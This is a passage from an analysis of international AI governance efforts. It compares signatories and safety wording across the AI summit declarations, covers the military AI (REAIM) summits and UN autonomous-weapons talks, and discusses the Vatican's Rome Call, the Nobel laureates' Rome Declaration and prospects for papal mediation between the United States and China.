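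Sources differ on how many countries and organizations backed the New Delhi Declaration, mainly because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organizations when the text came out on 21 February, matching Nolan's total of 88. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries, including Bangladesh. Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia and has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

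China endorsed the declaration even though it was "all but absent" from the meeting, in Perrigo's words. The summit fell in the same week as Chinese New Year, and India is a strategic rival of China. China gave up little by endorsing the text, because every initiative in it is voluntary and it emphasizes development and respect for national sovereignty, as China does at the UN. India got China's endorsement but not the Chinese officials and scientists it would have needed for any practical work on safety.

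### Who endorsed what

The official lists show how the two powers moved in and out of the series.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28, plus New Zealand from October 2024 | 10 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| Organizations | EU | EU | EU | EU, African Union Commission | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |
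| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holy See | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The Canadian copy of the Paris list has 60 entries, while CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs.

Eighteen countries and the EU backed a main text at each of the four summits, counting the ministers' statement for Seoul. They include France, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland. The group does not include the United States, which did not back the Paris text; China, which did not back the Seoul statement; or Britain, which started the series.

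African participation grew from three countries at Bletchley to twelve in New Delhi. But Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, endorsed the Paris statement and not the New Delhi one.

### Did wider support weaken the safety content?

The safety wording became weaker as the lists of signatories grew. The 28 countries at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm. The Seoul texts were the most specific and had the fewest signatories. The Paris statement mentions safety several times but specifies only one risk, to the integrity of information. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk", and instead uses "secure", "trustworthy" and "robust".

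The New Delhi declaration comes closer to achieving comparable testing than any of the other three tasks. It recognizes a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. This could help a country without its own testing program. But the declaration does not ask developers to use the collection or governments to compare their results.

The wording may have weakened for reasons other than the larger number of signatories. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text, so 26 of its signatories had already accepted much stronger language about danger. Some of the newcomers may have objected to repeating that language, but there are at least two other explanations.

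One reason the summit statements changed is the change of government in Washington. The Trump administration refused the Paris statement, which supported the UN dialogue and scientific panel, and accepted the New Delhi statement, which mentions neither. The New Delhi statement also endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that suits the American position. Anyone drafting a text for both the US and China in 2026 had good reason to leave out the UN process and most of the language about risk.

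The hosts also had different aims. Britain wanted to discuss the safety of frontier AI, while France and India wanted investment and wider access to AI. So India might have written much the same declaration for 30 countries as it did for 90.

The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence that the United States and China can agree on strong safety language, but it committed them to little. They agreed that AI might cause catastrophic harm, but not to exchange test results or stop at a particular threshold. Plans for joint testing and thresholds came in Seoul, in texts that China didn't sign. Commitments may therefore be a bigger obstacle to agreement than warnings.

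Some safety work has continued regardless of the declarations. Britain released a new International AI Safety Report before the New Delhi summit, and Yoshua Bengio presented it there. According to Brookings, it covers model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specific precaution if a model reaches a specific capability. The OECD also runs a framework, developed by the G7 and introduced at the Paris summit, for AI companies to report on their own practices. The declarations make the decline in safety work look steeper than it was, though neither the report nor the framework obliges governments to act.

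The rest of the world also has limited leverage over the United States and China. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that nothing forces the two countries to coordinate with everyone else on AI. A host can bring 90 governments together without securing the two or three decisions that would make AI systems safer.

### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition center in Geneva, about seven weeks after the UN Global Dialogue meets in New York. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are using AI to bring prosperity and progress to everyone, and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The official aims include the word "safe" again, after the New Delhi text left it out.

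The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She was director-general of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to help set the summit's scientific and international direction, attract senior participants and encourage new initiatives. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in preparatory events called "Road to Geneva".

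Switzerland worked closely with India on the preparations, which gives the series some continuity without a secretariat. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the existing budget will cover the costs, with additional contributions from third parties. If companies contribute, Switzerland will need to make clear that they have not paid for influence over the agenda.

The Swiss government has kept the program open to changes in the technology, and its published plan doesn't promise a declaration. Swiss neutrality may help with the invitations, but the choice of subject will matter more to the outcome. One option would be to return to the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, which would define when a dangerous capability should trigger extra safeguards. A proposal for these thresholds would give the Geneva summit a clearer safety purpose than the Paris or New Delhi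 summits had, but it would also be much harder for the United States and China to endorse.

### The military summits

The Dutch foreign and defense ministries organized the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The resulting Call to Action urged governments to make the responsible military use of AI a higher political priority.

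Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states endorsed the summit's text, including the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* puts the total at more than 60 and notes critics' complaint that the text did not deal with AI-guided drones.

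The two powers already disagreed about where to continue the work. China recommended the UN, while the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November 2023, 30 other countries had joined the American declaration, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023), but China and Russia had not. Its supporters held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. The process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. It had depended on US support, and no other country took it over.

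The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a 20-item Blueprint for Action. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). According to Just Security, China objected mainly to wording on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, only 35 endorsed its "Pathways to Action" at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of endorsing states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. Neither the United States nor China is on it. China did endorse the earlier text from The Hague, although Dawn's report implies that it stayed out of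 both previous texts.

The A Coruña text covers human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares the text with the advice of an expert commission that the Dutch government had set up. The text includes two of the commission's five main recommendations but leaves out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

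China's refusal to endorse the A Coruña text suggests that it objected to more than the nuclear wording in Seoul, because the new text left out the requirement for human control over nuclear use. Three other nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed the new text.

The United States had changed its policy more openly. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. In an explanation quoted by Just Security, it repeated Kratsios's objection to "centralized control" and extended that objection to control over American soldiers. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and allowed "any lawful use" of AI.

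REAIM can continue without either power, because the Netherlands and South Korea started it and other middle powers support it. But RSIS found no sign at the end of the A Coruña summit that anyone would host a fourth. The Dutch and South Koreans have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where their 2025 resolution called for three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. This gives them another way to pursue the subject if the summits end, but the United States voted against the resolution, so the problem of participation remains.

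### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are older and more formal. They concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts has worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Its mandate expires at the end of 2026, so the treaty's review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November had to decide what would come next. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the conference beforehand as a chance to discuss the basis of a future agreement.

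Midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them belong to the treaty, that is more than three-quarters of its members. The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, a result that Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes as the bare minimum. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

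That opposition was effective because the expert group works by consensus, so a few states can prevent the rest from starting negotiations. At a REAIM summit, a state that dislikes the text can refuse to endorse it but can't stop others from doing so. That is why 45 countries could endorse the A Coruña text without the United States or China, while the 98 supporters of a weapons treaty have been unable to start negotiations.

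Supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus. Before the conference, Just Security predicted loud calls for this if the expert group failed to get a negotiating mandate. The Assembly could begin negotiations over American and Russian objections, but neither country would have to join the resulting treaty. Supporters would have to judge whether such a treaty could still influence the American and Russian armed forces. It might discourage allies and suppliers from working on prohibited weapons, but it might also leave the main producers free to continue.

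### Why governments hold back on weapons

Each government can interpret general principles for itself, so a state can promise responsible use and keep every weapon it has. A ban would require it to give some of them up and trust rivals to do the same. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a drone needs a human operator's approval before it attacks, because a software update could remove that requirement after they left.

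A state that keeps its promise could therefore end up weaker than one that cheats. This fear affects governments that would accept a limit if they were sure everyone else would respect it. Better ways to check compliance would help, but they would require armed forces to reveal how their systems work. The A Coruña text asks states to share information on oversight only "where consistent with national security", and each state decides what that covers.

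Nuclear weapons make governments even more careful. RSIS argues that nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to set conditions on how they use their arsenals. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a Mexican proposal in the General Assembly about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Britain, France and Pakistan were among them but later endorsed the A Coruña principles. These three countries fit the distinction between general principles and limits on particular weapons better than the United States, which rejected both.

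Governments have accepted binding limits on weapons before, and the ministers in Seoul cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons in their statement on AI safety. But armed forces already use AI for everything from logistics to cyber operations and expect it to give them an advantage. A treaty on one kind of autonomous weapon would be easier for them to accept than a rule for all military AI, yet even that could not get a negotiating mandate in November.

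The number of signatures alone does not measure how demanding a military text is. Seoul's blueprint was more practical than The Hague's call to action and attracted about as many states, although China dropped out. Support fell in A Coruña after the United States turned against international rules for military AI, and RSIS also points to worsening relations between Washington and Europe. Washington and Beijing have continued to discuss human control of military AI with each other, most recently in November 2026, in talks where no other state has a vote.

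## What is the Rome Call, and could the Vatican bring the two powers together?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short statement of principles launched on 28 February 2020 by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned mainly with medical ethics. Two American companies and a UN agency were among the first to sign. The Vatican has since addressed AI in war and nuclear weapons, and some Catholic scholars and AI researchers want it to mediate between the United States and China.

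The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, conducts diplomacy as a sovereign entity, but it has no AI industry to protect and no army that would use the technology. It has full diplomatic relations with Washington but none with Beijing.

### What signatories accept

Most of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is about ethics, education and rights. It ends with six principles:

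- **Transparency:** AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** Developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
- **Responsibility:** Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** AI should not create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** AI systems must be able to work reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** They must work securely and respect users' privacy.

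The Academy calls this approach "algor-ethics", meaning that ethical principles are built into an algorithm from the start of its design. Some passages before the list are more specific. The Academy says people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and it wants governments to consider a "duty of explanation", which would require systems to give people the logic behind their decisions. It also supports new regulation for high-risk technologies such as facial recognition. The text does not mention weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

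The Rome Call doesn't include any means of enforcement. The RenAIssance Foundation, which Pope Francis set up in 2021, recruits signatories. According to the foundation's *Join Us*, organizations must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them to others and report on what they have done. They should not have adopted policies that conflict with the Call. The foundation mentions no audits, penalties or procedure for removing a signatory.

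Fortune (2020) expected critics to call the principles vague and impractical, as they had with other AI charters. That criticism still seems fair, because a company can decide for itself what "reliably" means, and two companies that have signed may test their systems in different ways. Of the four tasks of safety coordination, the Call comes closest to addressing comparable testing, but it doesn't specify any tests.

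### Who has signed

The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* lists five people who signed at the launch: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, Italian innovation minister Paola Pisano, and Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

At a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in October 2022, eight of the 28 universities represented signed the Rome Call. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024) describes Jewish and Muslim leaders signing at the Vatican in January 2023, and deans of Latin American universities signing that September. Vatican News (2024) reported that the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed in 2024.

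The largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders were among the sixteen new signatories, and participants came from eleven religions and thirteen nations. The foundation chose the city because the atomic bomb had made it a symbol of technology's destructive power.

The table groups the main signatories that the foundation and the Holy See have announced.

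| Sector | Signatories | Location or nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Italy's innovation ministry | Italy |
| UN agencies | FAO | Headquarters in Rome |
| Technology companies | Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Qualcomm, Salesforce | All American |
| Universities | 8 in October 2022, then a group from Latin America | United States 2, Spain 2, Croatia 1, Japan 1, Poland 1, South Africa 1; the Latin American total is not stated |
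| Religions | Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Anglican leaders, then 16 signatories in Hiroshima | Several regions |
| Individual endorsers | 19 | Italy 7, United States 3, Germany 2, Mexico 2, and 1 each from Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Portugal and Spain |

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Endorsers of the Rome Call* lists eleven individuals from Europe, eight from the Americas, and none from Asia or Africa. Smaller organizations have joined too, including a Shia Muslim association and a Catholic school in Dallas.

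None of the signatories in the table is a Chinese government body, company or university. The closest is Qu, a former Chinese vice minister of agriculture, but he signed for the FAO and did not commit China to anything. The table does not list every signatory, so a small Chinese institution may have signed. The Vatican probably would have publicized a large Chinese developer's signature, as it did Qualcomm's and Salesforce's.

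Another weakness of the corporate list is that it does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 2020, Fortune had already noted that Google, Amazon and Facebook were absent. To a Chinese official, a charter backed by the Vatican and five American companies may look less neutral than its sponsors intend.

The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) argues that the Call represents most of the world's population, because 85% of people identify with a religion and leaders of all the major religions have signed it. Few of those believers had any say in the decision to sign, and a religious leader's signature does not commit a government or a developer. The Hiroshima event is better evidence of the Vatican's convening power. A commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and a Muslim forum from Abu Dhabi helped organize it while Israel was at war in Gaza, and both joined an appeal for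 an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

### From company ethics to arms control

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis went beyond voluntary principles and urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. That June he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on the differences between artificial and human intelligence. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it, and so holds people responsible for what they do with AI systems. The Holy See endorsed the Paris summit's statement two weeks later.

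Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter that ranks among a pope's most authoritative teachings. *Magnifica Humanitas* is dated 15 May 2026, and he presented it in person ten days later. In it, he asks governments, AI developers and civil society not to leave the main decisions about AI to a technological elite. According to the National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?*, Leo repeatedly uses the Tower of Babel as an image of the global AI race, and regrets the loss of confidence in multilateral institutions just when countries need to cooperate.

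In the encyclical, he also criticizes nuclear deterrence and the new arms race. Popes have condemned nuclear weapons since the 1940s.

The Holy See then made a general offer to help the UN process. In July 2026, *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026) assured participants in the ITU's AI for Good summit of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue". The message did not propose talks between particular countries.

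### The Rome Declaration

On 16 July 2026, the day 29 states signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, a group of Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons at Rome's city hall. They had met for the previous two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, makes demands of both governments and companies:

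- Governments should adopt a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and no automated system should make the final decision to launch.
- No organization should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI without people, unless people can monitor and halt it. No government should permit it otherwise.
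- Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models do not follow them.
- Governments, companies and international organizations should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible, using verification and both internal and external evaluations.
- Nuclear-armed states should check that AI could not manipulate their forces or take control of them, give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

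The laureates also support the UN Scientific Panel and more research on how institutions could govern AI internationally. Maria Ressa, one of the Panel's chairs, attended the assembly.

The declaration goes further than the AI summit texts on agreed limits. Governments in Seoul planned to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, while the laureates name one and say what developers must have in place before attempting it. External evaluations would also help with comparable testing. The laureates do not ask states to notify one another of AI incidents.

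Some of the wording would still be difficult to use in a treaty. Officials would have to decide when integration becomes "reckless", and each nuclear power would probably argue that its own systems are careful. A state could also keep a person at the launch console but use AI for the warnings that person relies on. The laureates seem to recognize this, because they also ask for longer decision times and an end to postures that depend on launching as soon as a warning arrives.

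No government signed, and the people who asked for strict limits in July did not have the authority to impose them. Governments did back the WAICO agreement, but it set no limits on dangerous capabilities.

### Who went to Castel Gandolfo

The Vatican hosted the assembly but was not its only convener. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), the initiative came from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and a standing assembly of Nobel laureates. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (Pugwash, 2026) lists Pugwash, a long-established network of scientists working on disarmament, as another partner. Laureates had met in Chicago a year earlier, before the encyclical, and asked states to talk more about AI's military implications.

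About 200 people attended. *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* (Mares, 2026) puts the number of laureates at "more than two dozen", while Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) puts it at 30. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, and *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) also mentions researchers from OpenAI.

Several former leaders also came. The New World's *The pope, AI and nuclear war* names Romano Prodi of Italy, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Óscar Arias of Costa Rica and Muhammad Yunus of Bangladesh. Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026) counts 30 former heads of state and government. This is probably a mistake, because the Diocese of Hallam's advance notice, *World leaders, Nobel laureates, AI experts to gather at Borgo Laudato si’*, lists "representatives from 30 countries" separately from former leaders.

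A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences attended, which disarmament advocates welcomed because of the size of Russia's arsenal. Chinese participation is harder to establish. APLN, a network of specialists on nuclear risk in the Asia-Pacific, reports that Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, spoke on a panel about technology in the service of humanity. Neither Mares nor Clarke mentions anyone from a Chinese ministry, university or AI company. Most of the co-sponsors Mares lists are American institutions, so China would have had little part in choosing the subject even if it had sent someone.

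Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought the Vatican had brought together a group that arguably nobody else could have. The meeting supports that claim for scientists, religious leaders and Western AI researchers, but it does not show that the Vatican can bring together officials from rival governments.

The effect on policy is also uncertain. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on what governments and developers do next. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Their appeal overlaps with the declaration, but Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian who has attended meetings at Anthropic, told The New World that the link between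 the Pope's efforts and the companies' interest in a slowdown was "correlation rather than proof of causation".

### The case for mediation

Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and has advised the Vatican on AI, thinks the Church may be the only institution that can lead the moral discussion. He told the National Catholic Register that no other religion is both big enough and centrally organized. He also argued that the Holy See, unlike national governments, has no investments in AI. Will Jones of the Future of Life Institute pointed to the Vatican's earlier work against nuclear proliferation and human cloning.

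The Register's experts suggested three possible forms of mediation: a global summit led by the Pope, Vatican-hosted talks between American and Chinese AI companies, or quiet work by the Holy See's diplomats. The most developed proposals are Joanna Wiaterek's in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, and two of them rely on the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Its members are mostly scientists rather than clergy, and include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

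| Proposal | Participants | Intended result | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single study day or week | Leading American and Chinese scientists | A joint report on AI risks | The Academy's 2010 study week on disarmament | Little influence on national policy |
| A forum every six months or so | Leading scientists from both countries | Regular exchange of forecasts and safety concerns | Meetings at the Academy in the 1980s between scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain | Participants may withdraw when relations are tense |
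| Talks hosted by the Pope | American and Chinese officials | A binding agreement to slow the race | Argentina and Chile in 1984, the United States and Cuba in 2014 | Neither government may agree to come, and the Vatican can't enforce the result |

Wiaterek suggests that scientists should meet before any official talks, which might otherwise seem idealistic. That order makes sense because scientists could find out which dangers both sides recognize, and officials would then have something specific to negotiate. The scientists' meetings would be useful even if the official talks never happened.

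Washington has shown some interest in the Pope's views. Vice President Vance, a Catholic convert, called the encyclical "profound". In an earlier interview that Wiaterek quotes, he said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was. But in the same answer he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. Vance welcomes the Church's moral guidance, but the administration may not accept limits negotiated in Rome.

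### What earlier mediation needed

The precedents for official talks are only partly encouraging. In December 1978 Argentina and Chile came close to war over islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. John Paul II sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè to both capitals. In January 1979 the two governments promised not to use force and formally asked the Pope to mediate. They signed a treaty at the Vatican in November 1984, after an elected government had replaced Argentina's military one.

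Both countries were mostly Catholic, both had asked for help, and their dispute was over something negotiators could draw on a map. Even so, reaching an agreement took nearly six years and a change of government.

The Holy See played a smaller part in US-Cuban relations, where Francis helped the two governments finish a negotiation they had already chosen to start. American and Cuban officials began secret talks in 2013. Francis wrote to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro the following year, and the Vatican then received both delegations. In December 2014 the two presidents announced that they would restore diplomatic relations.

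The war in Ukraine is an example of what happens without that choice. Leo offered the Vatican as neutral ground for peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, but later said that the Holy See lacked the political leverage to get them to negotiate, the Register reports. Both countries are mainly Orthodox, so his moral authority over Catholics gave him little influence over either.

Mediating between the United States and China on AI would be more like mediating in Ukraine than in the Beagle Channel dispute. Neither government has asked the Pope to mediate, and Chinese leaders belong to an officially atheist party. A limit on AI capabilities would also be harder to define than a border, and it could be out of date within months. Wiaterek acknowledges that companies make many of the key decisions. The governments would also need technical experts to check compliance, which the Vatican could not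 do.

### The Holy See and Beijing

China is the bigger obstacle to Vatican mediation. The Holy See is one of the few governments that still recognize Taiwan as the Republic of China, and Beijing does not open diplomatic relations with any state that does. The Pope therefore has no ambassador in Beijing who could privately test an idea with Chinese officials. Chinese officials who attended formal talks at the Vatican would also give publicity to a government that recognizes Taiwan.

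The Vatican and China have one standing arrangement, a provisional agreement they signed in 2018 on appointing Catholic bishops in China. It gives Chinese authorities a role in choosing candidates and leaves final approval to the pope. The two sides have never published the text. They have renewed the agreement three times, most recently in October 2024 for four years.

The agreement has not ended their disputes. In 2023 Chinese authorities moved a bishop to Shanghai without Rome's consent, and Francis approved the transfer three months later. Critics of the agreement could see this as a warning about AI talks, since the Holy See accepted Beijing's move in order to protect their relationship.

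Green told the Register that the United States would at least listen to the Pope but that "China is absolutely not willing". His claim about China is probably too strong. The bishops agreement shows that Beijing will negotiate with the Holy See, even for years, when it wants something that only the Holy See can give. The Vatican has much less to offer on AI. It controls no chips, models or markets, and China already has its own organization in Shanghai and good access to the UN.

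Beijing may also see the Holy See's neutrality differently. The Holy See has no commercial interest in AI, as Green says, but in China it wants to protect Catholics and keep some control over their bishops. That gives it a reason to go easy on Beijing when mediating. Leo is also the first pope from the United States. He has criticized the AI race in general rather than siding with his country, but Chinese officials could still use his nationality as a reason to decline Vatican mediation.

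### Gaetan's doubts and a smaller role

Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, doubts the Holy See will try to mediate. He thinks Leo's purpose is to teach and to influence the people who build AI. "I do not see mediation as a likely activity flowing from this encyclical," he told the Register, least of all in 2026. He believes neither power has shown any interest in negotiating restraint, and that it would probably take a disaster to change that. Paolo Carozza, an international lawyer at Notre Dame, said the chances of a meaningful international agreement looked "very poor".

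Camosy replied to a similar criticism, that the Pope is naive. He said Leo knows how difficult cooperation would be and asks for it because it is the best option available. He also pointed out that the Cold War powers cooperated when the danger was great enough. Gaetan could still be right about mediation, though, because those powers negotiated their main arms agreements directly with each other.

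The US-China talks on military AI in November 2026 have since weakened one part of Gaetan's argument by suggesting at least some interest in limits. But the two governments met directly, so a papal mediator looks less necessary.

The Vatican's own recent partnerships also fall short of mediation, since the partners are neither American nor Chinese. The RenAIssance Foundation says it presented an agreement with the UN-mandated University for Peace in March 2026, and that the Academy for Life signed another on AI ethics with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November.

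Scholars may be able to do more than diplomats to bring the two powers together. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scholars met in Rome at a Georgetown University symposium. Georgetown is a Jesuit university but not part of the Holy See, so Chinese participants could attend without raising the question of diplomatic recognition. Scholars cannot commit their governments, and one symposium is far from an agreement. But it included people from Chinese institutions, which the much larger Nobel assembly apparently did not.

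The Pontifical Academy of Sciences could build on this by holding Wiaterek's study week and limiting it to one topic. AI in nuclear warning systems would be a good choice, since the Academy has dealt with nuclear risk before and both countries have reason to fear a false alarm. American and Chinese scientists could describe how such a system might fail without revealing how their own forces work, and their report would add to the shared evidence about AI risks. Beijing would still have some control over the outcome, because researchers at Chinese state institutions generally need official permission to attend meetings abroad.

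## How do Washington, Beijing and AI companies court neutral hosts and moral authorities?

The Holy See can be useful to the United States, China and AI companies even if it never mediates between them. A company whose founder appears beside the Pope looks more responsible, and may get a chance to influence what he teaches. A neutral country can provide a venue that rivals will accept, the UN Secretary-General can lend a new organization some of the UN's standing, and a state with a vote or uranium mines can make a coalition larger or more useful. In return, these intermediaries get access to leaders, money, technology, status or attention to their own concerns.

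Speeches, signatures and contracts show who has approached whom, but the two sides rarely say what they hoped to gain, so most accounts of their motives are commentators' inferences.

### The White House and the Pope

The best-documented American approach to the Vatican came shortly before the encyclical. On 5 May 2026, Brian Burch, the US ambassador to the Holy See, told reporters in Rome that the United States welcomed the Vatican's input on regulating AI, according to the National Catholic Register's *US ‘Welcomes’ Vatican Input on AI Regulation, Says Ambassador Burch*. He would not say whether Washington would sign an agreement brokered by the Vatican, because the answer was "in the details". He also described the Holy See's comments on technology as "largely pastoral", meaning they dealt with broad principles.

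Burch hoped Leo would visit the United States, perhaps in 2027, and stop in Silicon Valley. A stop there would let the Pope make his case to the people who build the leading American models, and their companies could publicize it.

In a May 2025 interview, a year before the encyclical appeared, Vice President Vance called moral leadership on AI one of the "most profound and positive things" Pope Leo could do. He was praising the role before he could know what Leo would ask for, and he has separately urged governments not to "kill a transformative industry".

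President Trump has been less welcoming. In April 2026 he criticized Leo for calling for peace during the war in Iran, and he later called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". On 28 September a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reported his reply that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that political leaders, AI leaders and social organizations should discuss them together. It is unclear whether Burch's welcome, which fits a pope who offers general principles, extends to one who contradicts the president on policy.

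Leo can also seek influence through Congress. In *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026), Catholic policy experts said the encyclical was shaping discussions there and could help lead to rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. They want the encyclical to succeed, so they may overstate its effect. But both proposals have support that doesn't depend on the White House.

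### Does the Pope's position help China?

At the Aspen Ideas Festival in early July 2026, Peter Thiel, an American technology investor and early backer of Vance, said Pope Leo was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because regulation would slow American companies and give China an advantage. Faggioli (2026), a strong critic of Thiel, describes the remark in *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, along with "The Pope and the Antichrist", an article Thiel published on 15 July in the religious magazine First Things.

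Leo has appealed to developers and political leaders in general, and has not asked the United States to slow down alone. In September he was answering a question about both countries. Thiel's argument about the effects of Leo's appeals is more serious than his suggestion about whose side the Pope is on. Leo has far more influence in Washington, where many legislators and voters are Catholic, than in Beijing. If Congress restricted American developers at his urging and China did nothing, only American companies would be held back.

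Still, the first measures Catholic experts expect would protect children and workers and do little to slow the training of advanced models. Several large developers, including Anthropic, have also called for a slowdown, so Thiel's objection applies to them as much as to the Pope. His objection is a good argument against one country pausing alone, but it is weak against the joint action Leo wants.

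An intermediary may find it hard to avoid accusations like Thiel's. Faggioli recalls that John XXIII's 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, published after the Cuban Missile Crisis, dismayed political elites in the United States and Western Europe because it moved the Church away from its supposed role as chaplain to the West. By the same logic, criticism from an American investor might make Leo look more independent to Chinese officials, though there is no sign yet that it has.

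### The companies in Rome

The Vatican has been in contact with technology companies for about a decade. Under Pope Francis, church leaders regularly met technology executives for talks called the Minerva Dialogues, according to *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Star.
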